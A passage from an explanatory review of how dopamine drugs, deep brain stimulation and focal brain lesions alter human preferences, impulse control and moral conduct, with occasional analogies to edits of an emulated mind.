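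0.45 α₊(1 − V) = 0.55 α₋(1 + V)

If the two rates are equal, V is −0.10. If α₋ is half of α₊, V is 0.175/0.725, or about +0.24. The gambler now expects to gain 24 pence from a bet that costs 10 pence on average, although they want money and dislike losing it just as much as before. The bet becomes attractive once α₋ falls below about 82 percent of α₊, because V is then above zero.

A dopamine agonist could plausibly produce such an imbalance. It activates dopamine receptors whether or not the dopamine neurons are firing, so it may mask the pauses in firing that follow a bad outcome. This would fit Frank and colleagues' finding that medicated patients learned less from bad outcomes. The gambling example is simplified, though, because real gamblers can also see how much money they have left.

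The 2024 review by Herz and colleagues describes another possibility, that dopamine in the striatum changes how heavily a person weighs benefits against costs when choosing, regardless of what they have learned. A gambler who weighed costs too lightly because of the drug should recover as it wore off, whereas one who had learned the wrong value would still need to unlearn it after stopping.

### How often agonists bring on compulsive behaviour

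Outside the laboratory, the main concern is impulse control disorders, in which a person repeatedly fails to resist harmful behaviour such as compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sex. Some researchers also count hobbies that take over a person's life, and punding, which is aimless, repetitive activity such as sorting objects.

The largest survey, DOMINION, covered 3,090 Parkinson's patients at specialist centres in the United States and Canada. The researchers selected patients at random during scheduled visits and interviewed them, with support from a manufacturer, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. According to the medical news site MDedge, which covered the results when Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues first presented them, 17 percent of patients taking an agonist had an impulse control disorder at the time, compared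 with 7 percent of other patients. Compulsive buying affected 7.2 percent of agonist users and 2.9 percent of other patients. The corresponding rates were 5.6 and 1.7 percent for binge eating, 4.4 and 1.7 percent for compulsive sexual behaviour, and 3.5 and 1.6 percent for gambling.

A survey at one moment misses patients who have already recovered and those who will develop a disorder later. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) therefore followed 411 patients over time, starting when they had had the disease for five years or less (MDedge, *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*). An estimated 46 percent would develop a disorder within five years. Patients who had ever taken an agonist were about four times as likely to have one as those who never had, though the plausible range is wide,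 from 1.8 to 10 times. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more risk, as one would expect if the drugs were the cause. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, was not strongly associated with these disorders.

*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) studied 470 Parkinson's patients in Luxembourg, including elderly people and people with reduced mobility to try to make the sample more typical. Of the patients taking dopamine agonists, 15.4 percent reported a disorder, against 6.9 percent of those not taking them. The rate among people without Parkinson's was 4.6 percent, close enough to the non-users' rate that the difference could be chance, so the disease alone does not seem to be responsible. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the rate rose from 7.9 to 26.5 percent in those who took agonists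 throughout and stayed at 5.6 percent in those who took none.

Rates of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients vary widely between studies. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai*, found them in 9 of 217 patients, about 4 percent. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45 percent of patients had at least one impulse control behaviour, but that figure includes excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* reports that in ICARUS, a large Italian study, the rate stayed between 26.5 and 29.3 percent over two years.

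Much of this variation probably comes from how researchers define and look for the disorders. Turcano, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control disorders and use of dopamine agonists*, cite a study in which a screening questionnaire flagged about 58 percent of young patients, but also 33 percent of healthy people their age. The team searched the Mayo Clinic's records for people whose Parkinson's began by age 50, and found that 60 of the 415 who had taken an agonist, or 14.5 percent, had developed a disorder. Medical records probably miss some cases because doctors do not always ask about gambling or sex.

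Studies agree much more on the link between agonists and impulse control disorders than on how common the disorders are. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026), a brief review of research published up to 2024, singles out two agonists, pramipexole and ropinirole. Both bind strongly to the D3 receptor, a dopamine receptor common in the brain's reward circuits. The risk from ropinirole grows with its concentration in the blood, whereas pramipexole is risky even at low concentrations. A Hong Kong study, *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), found less risk with an older agonist, bromocriptine, than with either of these drugs.

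People can develop these disorders without having Parkinson's disease. Doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs and some pituitary tumours, and Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, note that patients who take them for other conditions are also at high risk. The loss of dopamine neurons in Parkinson's may make a patient more vulnerable, but it cannot be necessary for the disorders to develop.

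### Why most users escape, and what happens when they stop

Most people who take an agonist never develop a disorder. To test whether the drug harms only people who were already impulsive, Marín-Lahoz and colleagues studied 100 Parkinson's patients who were taking dopamine drugs and had no previously known disorder. Interviews revealed a disorder in 31 of them. These 31 scored no higher than the rest on a questionnaire about impulsiveness and did no worse on a computer test in which they had to press a key for every letter except X.

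Among the patients with a disorder, however, those who pressed for X more often had more severe problems, with a correlation of 0.53. Questionnaire scores correlated more weakly with severity, at 0.33. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for this weaker correlation, but with 31 patients it should be about 0.07.) Marín-Lahoz and colleagues suggest that the drug creates the urge and that self-control then determines how far the person acts on it.

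Their sample may not be representative, because none of the 31 had a gambling disorder. Most were overeating or had become absorbed in activities such as tidying and board games. Other researchers do find that personality affects who develops a disorder. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, found that affected patients were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill and a previous impulse control disorder. Younger age, depression, drinking, smoking and a family history of these disorders also raise the risk. Researchers have also proposed several genes, but Binck and colleagues caution that larger studies need to confirm them.

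Another possible reason is that different parts of the striatum need different amounts of dopamine. Parkinson's disease usually damages the dopamine supply to the upper part, which is important for movement, before the supply to the lower part, which is important for reward. A dose large enough to restore movement could then be too large for the reward circuits. Marín-Lahoz and colleagues raise this possibility because affected patients were taking more dopamine medication than others with equally severe movement problems, though their study was not designed to test it. If they are right, the risk would depend partly on how unevenly the disease has progressed in each patient.

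Most patients improve when they stop taking the agonist. Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders resolved gradually. Turcano and colleagues report that the disorders resolved in 40 of the 60 Mayo Clinic patients after doctors reduced or stopped the drug. They also write that doctors reduced the dose in 40 of the 60 and that all 40 improved or recovered. Some of the other 20 may therefore never have had their dose reduced, so the recovery rate among patients who did could be higher than two-thirds.

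Marín-Lahoz and colleagues cite studies in which 13 to 39 percent of patients with impulse control disorders did not improve after withdrawal. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson and RBD* (2019) covered people in the early stages of Parkinson's. Many of their impulse control problems persisted or got worse, and mood and support networks affected how severe the problems were.

Gradual recovery fits the idea that patients have to unlearn what they learned on the drug, but this evidence is weak because doctors usually reduce agonists in steps, which would make recovery gradual anyway. If the idea is right, an emulated mind that reversed a faulty rewrite but kept everything it had learned in the meantime might not return to its old preferences immediately.

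### The price of hurting a stranger

Compulsive gambling mainly concerns what people want for themselves. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single dose of a drug could change how people treat someone else. They gave healthy volunteers either a drug or a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which. One study of 89 people used citalopram, an antidepressant that boosts the chemical messenger serotonin, and another of 86 people used levodopa.

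The experimenters first adjusted an electric shock to each volunteer's wrist until the volunteer found it mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The volunteer always got the money, but the shocks were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices at random, and the experimenters carried it out.

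Crockett and colleagues modelled each choice as a trade-off. Apart from an adjustment for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, the value of switching from one option to the other is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ measures aversion to harm on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. In general, someone is indifferent when each extra shock brings them κ/(1 − κ) in extra money, so this is the price at which they will inflict one. Each volunteer had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

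On placebo, people asked for about 10 pence more per shock to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram raised the amount people asked for from 35 to 60 pence per shock to themselves and from 44 to 73 pence per shock to the stranger. Over the whole session, people on citalopram chose 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger than the placebo group did. People on levodopa did not ask for significantly more to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than the placebo group did.

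To distinguish these effects from simple haste, the researchers had volunteers press a key to add shocks in some trials and to remove them in others. A drug that merely made people press before thinking would increase harm only when pressing added shocks. The researchers found that this kind of impulsiveness could not explain either drug's effect. The drugs also did not change how much pain people could tolerate or how averse they were to losses.

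The evidence for levodopa is weaker than for citalopram. Levodopa narrowed the gap between the two prices (p = 0.04), but did not significantly change either price alone. The two drugs' effects on the gap also did not differ significantly when compared directly. Volunteers with a lower body weight, who received more levodopa per kilogram, seemed to respond more strongly, but this was not quite significant either.

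It is also unclear why levodopa would have this effect. On placebo, people took longer to decide about the stranger's pain than about their own, and levodopa reduced this delay. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people are normally unsure how much a stranger will suffer and so choose cautiously, and that dopamine may make them less unsure. In that case levodopa would change people's beliefs about the stranger's pain, and they might care about the stranger as much as before. Alternatively, the brain may register a shock meant for someone else as good news for oneself, and dopamine may strengthen that response. Crockett and colleagues note that brain imaging could help decide between these explanations, because they expect the first to involve the frontal lobes and the second the striatum.

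### Why surgery makes the disorders rarer

Impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling or overspending, usually improve after surgery for STN stimulation, even if the stimulation makes patients decide too soon. None of the 14 Mayo Clinic patients who had a disorder and received STN stimulation got worse. In Luxembourg, 3 of the 19 patients with stimulators reported a disorder, and stimulation was not significantly associated with having one.

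In their 2024 review, Herz and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to reduced medication. Once stimulation has relieved a patient's movement problems, doctors can lower the dose of dopamine drugs, which are the main cause of the disorders. They argue that the haste researchers measure in the laboratory is real but is a different problem. Stimulation shortens deliberation, whereas dopamine drugs affect how people weigh benefits against costs, how willing they are to wait for a reward, and what they learn from bad outcomes. Someone who deliberates less will make more mistakes without necessarily becoming fonder of risk. They may even fall back on habit, which for people with Parkinson's means being cautious about risk. A more typical mistake would be for a patient with poor balance to get up from a chair too quickly.

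The two models describe very different problems. A gambler who correctly values the losing bet at −0.10 will sometimes accept it by mistake if stimulation lowers the decision threshold, and more time to think would help. If the gambler has instead learned to value the same bet at +0.24, the drift favours betting, so a higher threshold would only make them accept it more reliably.

Most experiments support the distinction. STN stimulation has generally had no significant effect on whether Parkinson's patients choose a small reward now or a larger one later, or on how well they learn from negative feedback. In *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Voon, Droux and colleagues (2016) found an exception in a study of 12 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Surgeons had placed the electrodes towards the front and inner side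 of the STN, an area involved more in thinking and emotion than in movement.

These patients had to work out which of two jars a series of coloured beads was coming from. One jar contained 80 percent red beads and the other 80 percent blue, and the patients could ask for up to 20 beads before answering. They asked for an average of 12.6 with stimulation off and 10.7 with it on, while healthy people asked for 5.5. Stimulation moved the patients closer to normal, and they were just as confident in their answers.

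But stimulation also made them less patient about money. Psychologists commonly describe the present value of an amount A after a delay D as A/(1 + kD), where a higher k means the person discounts the future more steeply. With k at 0.01 per day, £100 in 30 days is worth about £77 today, and with k at 0.02 it is worth about £63. Stimulation raised k. Unlike a lower threshold, a higher k is a change in what the patients preferred. Neither this result nor the one with the beads would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing two main outcomes. Still, the study suggests that moving an electrode a few millimetres might determine whether stimulation affects only when a person chooses or also what they want.

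Lower doses of medication don't explain every patient's outcome either. Some patients first develop an impulse control disorder after surgery, and Turcano and colleagues cite reports of existing disorders getting worse. They also mention a suggestion that stimulation itself relieves these disorders. Researchers could separate the effects of stimulation and medication by comparing patients whose doses fell after surgery with similar patients whose doses stayed the same.

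Herz and colleagues doubt that stimulation could ever improve movement without affecting decisions at all, because the same networks contribute to both. Better timing might still reduce the effect on decisions. In one experiment they describe, patients received short bursts of stimulation while they judged moving dots. Bursts around the time the dots appeared made patients less able to delay their answers when they had been told to be accurate. Bursts several hundred milliseconds later affected how fast patients moved, and the two effects were not correlated.

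## What do focal brain lesions do to preferences and moral conduct?

A focal lesion is damage limited to one part of the brain, usually from a stroke, a tumour or a head wound. Electrodes and drugs alter how a circuit works, but a lesion permanently removes part of it, much as a rewrite might delete model neurons to save computation. The comparison is loose, partly because stroke damage follows the blood vessels rather than the borders between brain areas, and often cuts nerve fibres that were only passing through. Doctors also cannot reverse a lesion to see whether the old preferences return. The rest of the brain reorganises over the following months and years, so a patient's behaviour reflects both the loss and the adjustment to it.

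### What a lesion shows that a brain scan cannot

A scan can show that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) becomes more active when someone looks at a thing they want, but this activity might be a by-product rather than something wanting depends on. If people want things differently after losing the area, it probably contributed to their wanting.

*Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews how well conclusions from brain scans hold up in patients with vmPFC damage. It finds little evidence that the vmPFC causes pleasure, even though activity there rises with how much people enjoy food, wine, music or winning money. One study found that patients with vmPFC damage reported less happiness than patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. But in a larger study of war veterans with penetrating head wounds, those who had lost the vmPFC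 on both sides were no more likely than others to have lost their capacity for pleasure. In gambling experiments, patients with vmPFC damage still rated their wins as pleasant. Likewise, an emulated mind would not know which of its neurons it could safely delete just from recording which ones were active while it enjoyed a song.

The vmPFC seems to matter more when the value of something changes. Patients with damage there usually learn that one picture always brings a reward and another does not, but most studies find that they are slow to switch when the rewarded picture changes. Some studies found that patients were less willing to wait for a larger reward or more willing to gamble, while others found no difference from healthy people. Messimeris and colleagues suspect that some of this disagreement arises because the patients' choices vary so much from one occasion to the next.

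### Choices that go round in circles

One such patient, EVR, could take hours to decide where to have dinner. He compared the restaurants' menus and seating plans and drove to each one to see how busy it was, but still could not choose. Fellows and Farah, and later Camille and colleagues, looked for similar trouble in groups of patients with vmPFC damage by giving them many simple choices. They found that the patients contradicted their own choices more often than healthy people did.

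The contradictions were failures of transitivity. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Lisbon to one in Rome, and a week in Rome to one in Oslo. If her preferences are transitive, she also prefers Lisbon to Oslo. If she picks Oslo over Lisbon, her choices form a loop, and a travel agent could keep charging her a small fee to swap each trip for one she prefers, indefinitely.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, point out that a loop can arise in two ways. The woman might choose Oslo over Lisbon every time, in which case no ranking of the three cities could explain her choices. Or her ranking might waver, so that she would probably choose Lisbon if asked again tomorrow. Earlier researchers had counted loops, but a count cannot distinguish between these explanations. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the three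 choices would produce a loop a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are loops.

To tell them apart, researchers have to offer the same pairs repeatedly. Suppose that every choice follows some complete ranking, but that the ranking can differ from one moment to the next. Write P(A over B) for how often the person picks A over B. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so

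P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

If the woman picks Lisbon over Rome 90 percent of the time and Rome over Oslo 90 percent of the time, a mixture of rankings can explain her choices only if she also picks Lisbon over Oslo at least 80 percent of the time.

Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with vmPFC damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between artworks, between chocolate bar brands, and between gambles. For the main test, each category had five items of similar value, and everyone saw each of the ten pairs 15 times. None of the people with vmPFC damage significantly broke the rule in any category. Healthy people did so in five of 60 tests, four of which involved gambles.

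The patients did waver more. One patient, for example, chose their favourite artwork in only eight to ten of its 15 pairings with each of the other four. In the drift diffusion model, the patients differed from healthy people in the noise, s, which was about a third higher. In the earlier example where a, v and s all equalled 1, raising s by a third would increase errors from 12 to about 24 percent, though the person would like the better option as much as before. More noise also makes decisions faster, and when patients picked an item they usually ranked lower, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for healthy people.

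The patients' preferences may not have remained intact. Someone who chose by tossing coins would also pass the test, since they would pick each option 50 percent of the time and the rule would then require a minimum of zero. The test can therefore expose a reliable loop, but it cannot show that a very erratic person has a ranking. The fitted model doesn't settle the question either, because it predicts the same choices and timings whether the noise doubles or the drift and the threshold both halve. Instead of more noise, the patients may have had weaker preferences and settled for less evidence. The problem may not be specific to the vmPFC, because in a separate set of choices people with other frontal damage produced nearly as many loops as those with vmPFC damage.

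Whether someone has lost their values depends heavily on whether their ranking of options has become inconsistent or disappeared. A man might choose his brother's birthday dinner over a work party 95 times out of 100 before a lesion and 75 times out of 100 after it. He still ranks his brother first, and anyone who asked him often enough would find that out, but he now misses one birthday dinner in four, and his brother may well conclude that he has stopped caring. An emulated mind with the same fault could ask itself the question many times and go with the majority answer, but this would not help if it had no ranking left.

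### Full, but still pressing the button

EVR's trouble went beyond indecision. Despite warnings from his family and friends, he put all his savings into a building venture with a man his company had fired, and he went bankrupt.

Reber and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment with food, which Manohar and Akam (2017) describe in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*. Six patients with vmPFC lesions learned to press one key for a sweet snack and another for a savoury one. Two vending machines delivered the snacks in capsules. The researchers had picked snacks that each person liked equally. They then gave the person a bowl of one of them, told them to eat as much as they could, and let them use the machines again. Everyone knew they would have to eat whatever they collected.

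After eating their fill of one snack, healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage pressed less often for it. Patients with vmPFC lesions also told the researchers that they wanted that snack less, but they pressed for it as often as before, so the change in their desire no longer guided what they did.

Manohar and Akam point out that the machines went on delivering capsules during the final test, so healthy participants could have learned then to stop pressing for food they did not want. The patients may have been slow to change any habit that had stopped being useful, which would fit their difficulty when two pictures swap roles. A test with a key that stopped delivering anything would help separate the two problems. The damage may also have cut fibres running through the area, and six patients are too few to tell.

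With either explanation, the problem was in how the patients' wants guided their actions. If a rewrite damaged an emulated mind in this way, a questionnaire about its values could fail to detect the damage.

### Pushing the stranger

Moral judgement is harder to classify. In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients who had lost the vmPFC on both sides of the brain. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. The patients were more likely than healthy people or patients with other brain damage to approve of pushing the stranger. They gave similar answers in other dilemmas where saving several people meant directly harming one.

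The patients with vmPFC damage still agreed with everyone else on less personal dilemmas, such as whether to pull a lever that diverts the trolley onto one person. They also rejected acts that nearly everybody finds plainly wrong, such as abandoning one's own baby to avoid looking after it. So they had kept most of their moral rules. The usual explanation is that most people feel a strong aversion to killing someone with their own hands, and that vmPFC damage weakens it.

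Whether this counts as a change in values is debatable. A patient may always have thought that five lives outweigh one, and the lesion may have removed an aversion that overrode that belief. Or the aversion may have been part of a conviction that one must never use a person as a tool, which the patient would once have defended. Koenigs and colleagues had no answers from before the damage, so they could compare the patients only with other people. Most lesion research has this limitation because nobody knows in advance who will have a stroke.

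The patients do not seem to have become coldly calculating in general. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Koenigs and Tranel found that people with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers more often than others did, though someone who cared only about results would take the money. Answers to imaginary dilemmas are also weak evidence of what anyone would do in a real one.

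### A tumour that came back

The classic example of changed conduct is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his frontal lobes in 1848. According to his doctor's account in Messimeris and colleagues, he became foul-mouthed and would not part with a few pebbles for $1,000. However, very few first-hand descriptions of him exist, and he later worked for years as a coach driver in Chile, so he may have recovered much better than the legend suggests.

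*Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (Burns and Swerdlow, 2003) describes a more informative case. A married teacher of 40, with no history of attraction to children, began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and offered him a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning women there. Just before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed a large tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobe, which overlaps with the vmPFC. After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges went away, and he completed a treatment programme and returned home. Some months later he had headaches again and was secretly collecting pornography. The tumour had grown back, and after a second operation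 the urges went away again.

The urges came and went twice along with the tumour, so the two were very likely related. How the tumour affected him is less certain. The man knew throughout that his behaviour was wrong, and *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos et al., 2021) lists his moral reasoning as spared. He had been interested in adult pornography since he was young. The tumour may have given him a new desire or weakened his control over one he had never noticed. In either case, he acted on the urges despite keeping his moral commitment.

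Scarpazza and colleagues collected 19 cases in which paedophilic behaviour first appeared with a neurological illness. The damage was in the frontal lobes in some patients and in the temporal lobes, hypothalamus, hippocampus or basal ganglia in others, which is evidence against a single responsible region. Several patients had dementia, which damages many areas. Many had also become sexually disinhibited, irritable or careless, so a general loss of restraint could explain much of their behaviour. A 59-year-old man had undergone surgery for Parkinson's disease but was also taking the dopamine agonist pramipexole, which alone might explain his behaviour.

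The timing is seldom as clear as it was for the teacher. *The origins of evil* (Dugré and Potvin, 2022) examined 17 patients who had committed murder, assault, theft or other antisocial acts after a brain lesion. Ten of them showed little remorse, empathy or feeling. The antisocial behaviour was first reported an average of nine years after the lesion. Other events in those years could have contributed, including the loss of a job or marriage because of the injury. Dugré and Potvin also raise the possibility that the brain's reorganisation causes the behaviour. If an emulated mind kept learning after a faulty rewrite, its values might likewise change long after it had passed its checks.

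### From scattered lesions to a network

Lesions in different places can cause the same symptom, so many neurologists now look for a network that those places share. Their main tool is lesion network mapping, which *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders* (Nabizadeh and Aarabi, 2023) breaks down into four steps.

1. Researchers trace each patient's lesion onto a standard atlas of the brain.
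2. They turn to scans of healthy people, often about 1,000 of them lying at rest, and measure how closely activity at the site of the lesion rises and falls with activity everywhere else.
3. They keep only the strong connections, which gives a map for each patient of what the lesion probably disrupted.
4. They lay the maps over one another to see which regions most of the lesions have in common.

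In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 61 published cases in which people became aggressive or irritable after a lesion. No region was damaged in even half of the cases. But about 70 percent of the lesion sites were connected to the vmPFC and some neighbouring and deeper regions, and these connections helped distinguish the lesions from 716 others that had caused different symptoms.

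The team then used software to sort the 61 lesions by how similar their connections were, and two groups emerged. The 14 lesions in the smaller group shared connections to the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is important for motivation. The other 47 mostly shared connections to the vmPFC, the hippocampus and the amygdala, which helps produce emotional reactions. Miller and colleagues suggest that aggression comes from disturbed motivation in the smaller group and from lost inhibition in the larger one.

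The patients' behaviour gives this little support. The researchers found no difference between the groups in remorse, impulsiveness or irritability in the case descriptions. Twenty-five of the 47 patients in the larger group had committed a crime, compared with five of the 14 in the smaller one, but with so few patients that gap could easily be chance. The original reports did not describe the behaviour of 11 of the 61 patients, whom the researchers included because their crimes were violent. Where the descriptions were detailed enough, most of the aggression was reactive rather than planned. That suggests that these patients had lost control of their tempers, and gives no sign that they had come to approve of hurting people.

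### The dispute over the maps

In January 2026, a few weeks before the aggression study came out, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method has a basic mathematical flaw. They had noticed that published maps for conditions as different as migraine, addiction and post-traumatic stress looked much alike.

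Suppose the atlas divides the brain into 1,000 regions. The healthy scans then give a table C with 1,000 rows, in which each row lists how strongly one region is connected to all the others. Let m be a list that marks which regions a patient's lesion covers. Multiplying m by C picks out the matching rows of the table, and the final map adds up the results for all the patients:

map = m₁C + m₂C + m₃C + …

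With 1,000 patients, each with a lesion in a different region, this would add up every row of C. The map would then show each region's total connectivity in healthy people, whatever symptom the patients had. With only 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, the correlation between the map and these totals was already above 0.62. Randomly placed lesions gave much the same maps as real ones. In a reanalysis of 102 published maps, 78 showed a significant trace of the totals.

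Defenders of the method replied quickly. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, Harvard researchers who helped develop the technique or use it heavily, faulted the critics for leaving out a standard safeguard. Researchers normally compare their map with one from lesions that caused other symptoms, which should cancel out anything common to all lesions. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Aaron Boes, who also helped develop the method, recommended closely matched comparison groups and checks on whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients. He said his laboratory often found that it did, though Askham mentions a 2020 study in which the maps failed to predict people's difficulties after a stroke.

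The comparison with other lesions is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Van den Heuvel and colleagues simulated about 500,000 lesions and found that sets of lesions that overlapped only modestly usually passed the standard tests. Passing these tests may therefore show only that the lesions lie near one another, which a researcher could see without a network map.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, used a stricter check. They moved each set of lesions to random places in the brain 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap the same, and accepted a connection only if it was stronger than these random sets would produce. Some connections passed for loss of vision, amnesia and stuttering, and they involved plausible regions, such as the visual cortex for loss of vision. None passed for migraine or for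 randomly generated lesions. The critics had also run random-lesion checks, and 70 of the 78 maps they could test failed a lenient one. The two results could both be right if a few symptoms have real networks but most published maps do not show one.

Cui and colleagues did not test aggression. Miller and colleagues relied on the disputed comparison with other lesions. Their two groups have a further weakness, because software sorted the lesions by their connections, so the lesions in each group were bound to share connections. Dugré and Potvin tried to improve on the method by using brain scans of antisocial people instead of healthy ones. Even with a lenient threshold, they found no region that appeared in more than five of their 17 patients' maps. Nobody has yet shown that losing a particular network makes people aggressive or antisocial, so an emulated mind could not protect its moral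 conduct by leaving one such network unchanged.

### Patients who stay the same, or improve

Collections of case reports describe people who were chosen because they changed for the worse, so they cannot show how often that happens. To measure the rate, researchers would need to follow everyone with a given kind of lesion, including those who showed no notable change. The Vietnam Head Injury Study came closer by following a large group of wounded veterans. Those with frontal injuries were more aggressive on average than other veterans, but only a minority of them were violent.

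In experiments, many patients do not differ much from healthy people. In the study by Yu and colleagues, only four of the 13 people with vmPFC damage made significantly more circular choices than healthy people, and only three did after a correction for multiple comparisons. Those three did not differ from the other ten in lesion location, lesion size, age or education, though with 13 people only a large difference would have shown up. What a person was like before the damage and how the rest of their brain adapted may matter as much as the damage itself.

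Some patients change for the better after a brain lesion. In *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event* (2020), King, Manzel and colleagues asked relatives or friends of 97 people with brain lesions to rate what each person had been like before and after, including their irritability, distress, social behaviour and ability to plan. The patients who improved in at least one of these areas most often had lesions at the very front of the frontal lobes or in the upper outer part of the right frontal lobe, and their relatives described them as having been more difficult than the other patients beforehand. King and colleagues suggest that the damage toned down traits that had been extreme.

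Relatives rated the patient's earlier personality from memory, after an illness that might have killed the patient, so they may have judged the earlier personality too harshly or the new one too kindly. Patients with the worst initial ratings also had the most room to improve. A wife who is glad that her husband no longer loses his temper is judging by her own values, and he may never have wanted to change. If he used to get angry mainly about injustice, he might have preferred to go on getting angry.

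## How sensitive are human values to small changes in a circuit?

People who had lost the vmPFC on both sides of the brain kept most of their moral rules, yet a few volts in the nucleus accumbens gave Mr. B. a passion for Johnny Cash. To compare such cases we need some notion of sensitivity, which is the size of the change in a person's values for a given size of edit:

sensitivity = (change in values) / (size of edit)

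Neither quantity has an agreed unit. For stimulation, voltage is an incomplete measure of the edit, because tissue varies in how strongly it resists the current and the same voltage therefore reaches further in some people than in others. *Distance to white matter trajectories is associated with treatment response*, a study of stimulation for depression, estimated the reach from voltage and resistance together. Researchers also use computer models to estimate the volume of tissue that the current activates. *Modeling the volume of tissue activated in deep brain stimulation* (Patrick, Fleeting and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods. But doctors measure drugs in milligrams, and a drug dose has no clear equivalent in volume of activated tissue. In an emulation, one could count the altered connections, but a count would treat a slight weakening the same as a deletion.

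Changes in values are no easier to measure. The experiment with electric shocks measured aversion to a stranger's pain in pence per shock, and the one on patience measured a discount rate. Nobody knows how many pence per shock equal a given change in the discount rate, or how either compares with growing colder towards a brother. We can therefore compare different interventions only roughly. Within one patient, it is sometimes possible to quantify both the change in the circuit and the change in values.

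### From calm to ecstatic

*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) includes video of a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease and an electrode in each subthalamic nucleus. He was normally calm and quiet. At an earlier appointment, clinicians had adjusted his stimulation settings to treat a tremor, and fifteen minutes later he was clapping, kicking and laughing uncontrollably. They turned the stimulation down, but he kept behaving impulsively at home and grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. The impulsive behavior stopped after another neurologist changed the settings again.

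Two weeks later he came back so the team could repeat the changes on camera. They waited until six hours after his morning medication to limit its influence. He filled in a mood questionnaire on which higher scores mean a worse mood, and rated his excitement from 0 to 10.

His mood score began at 51. The clinicians raised the voltage on a low contact in the right STN from 2.8 to 3.5 volts. His score fell to 43, but his behaviour hardly changed. Then they switched on another contact on the left, at 2.5 volts. He immediately became ecstatic, paced, squatted in a corner and grabbed a female examiner by the leg. His score dropped to −4. Turning the right side back down made no difference (−3), but after the clinicians restored all the original settings, he became fairly calm again and scored 46. At the height of the episode, he had rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10.

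The same 0.7-volt change on the right went with a shift of eight points when he was calm and one point when he was ecstatic. If the eight points were more than chance, his sensitivity to the same edit depended on what the rest of his brain was doing. The change on the left was abrupt, but the clinicians switched that contact straight to 2.5 volts, so the film can't show whether his mood would have risen gradually or jumped at some point if they had raised the voltage slowly.

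Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence of a jump in *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*. They reviewed the records of 70 patients in Taiwan. A month after surgery, specialists had tested every contact on each patient's electrodes, raising the voltage in steps of 0.2 or 0.5 volts up to a maximum of 3.5. In 22 patients, at least one contact brought on hypomania, a milder form of mania, within a minute, at voltages ranging from 0.5 to 3 volts. At 0.5 volts, a 72-year-old man invited his doctors to a meal and showed them his collection of ancient coins. At 3 volts, a 73-year-old woman began talking compulsively and singing in the laboratory. The hypomania ended soon after the specialists switched off the current.

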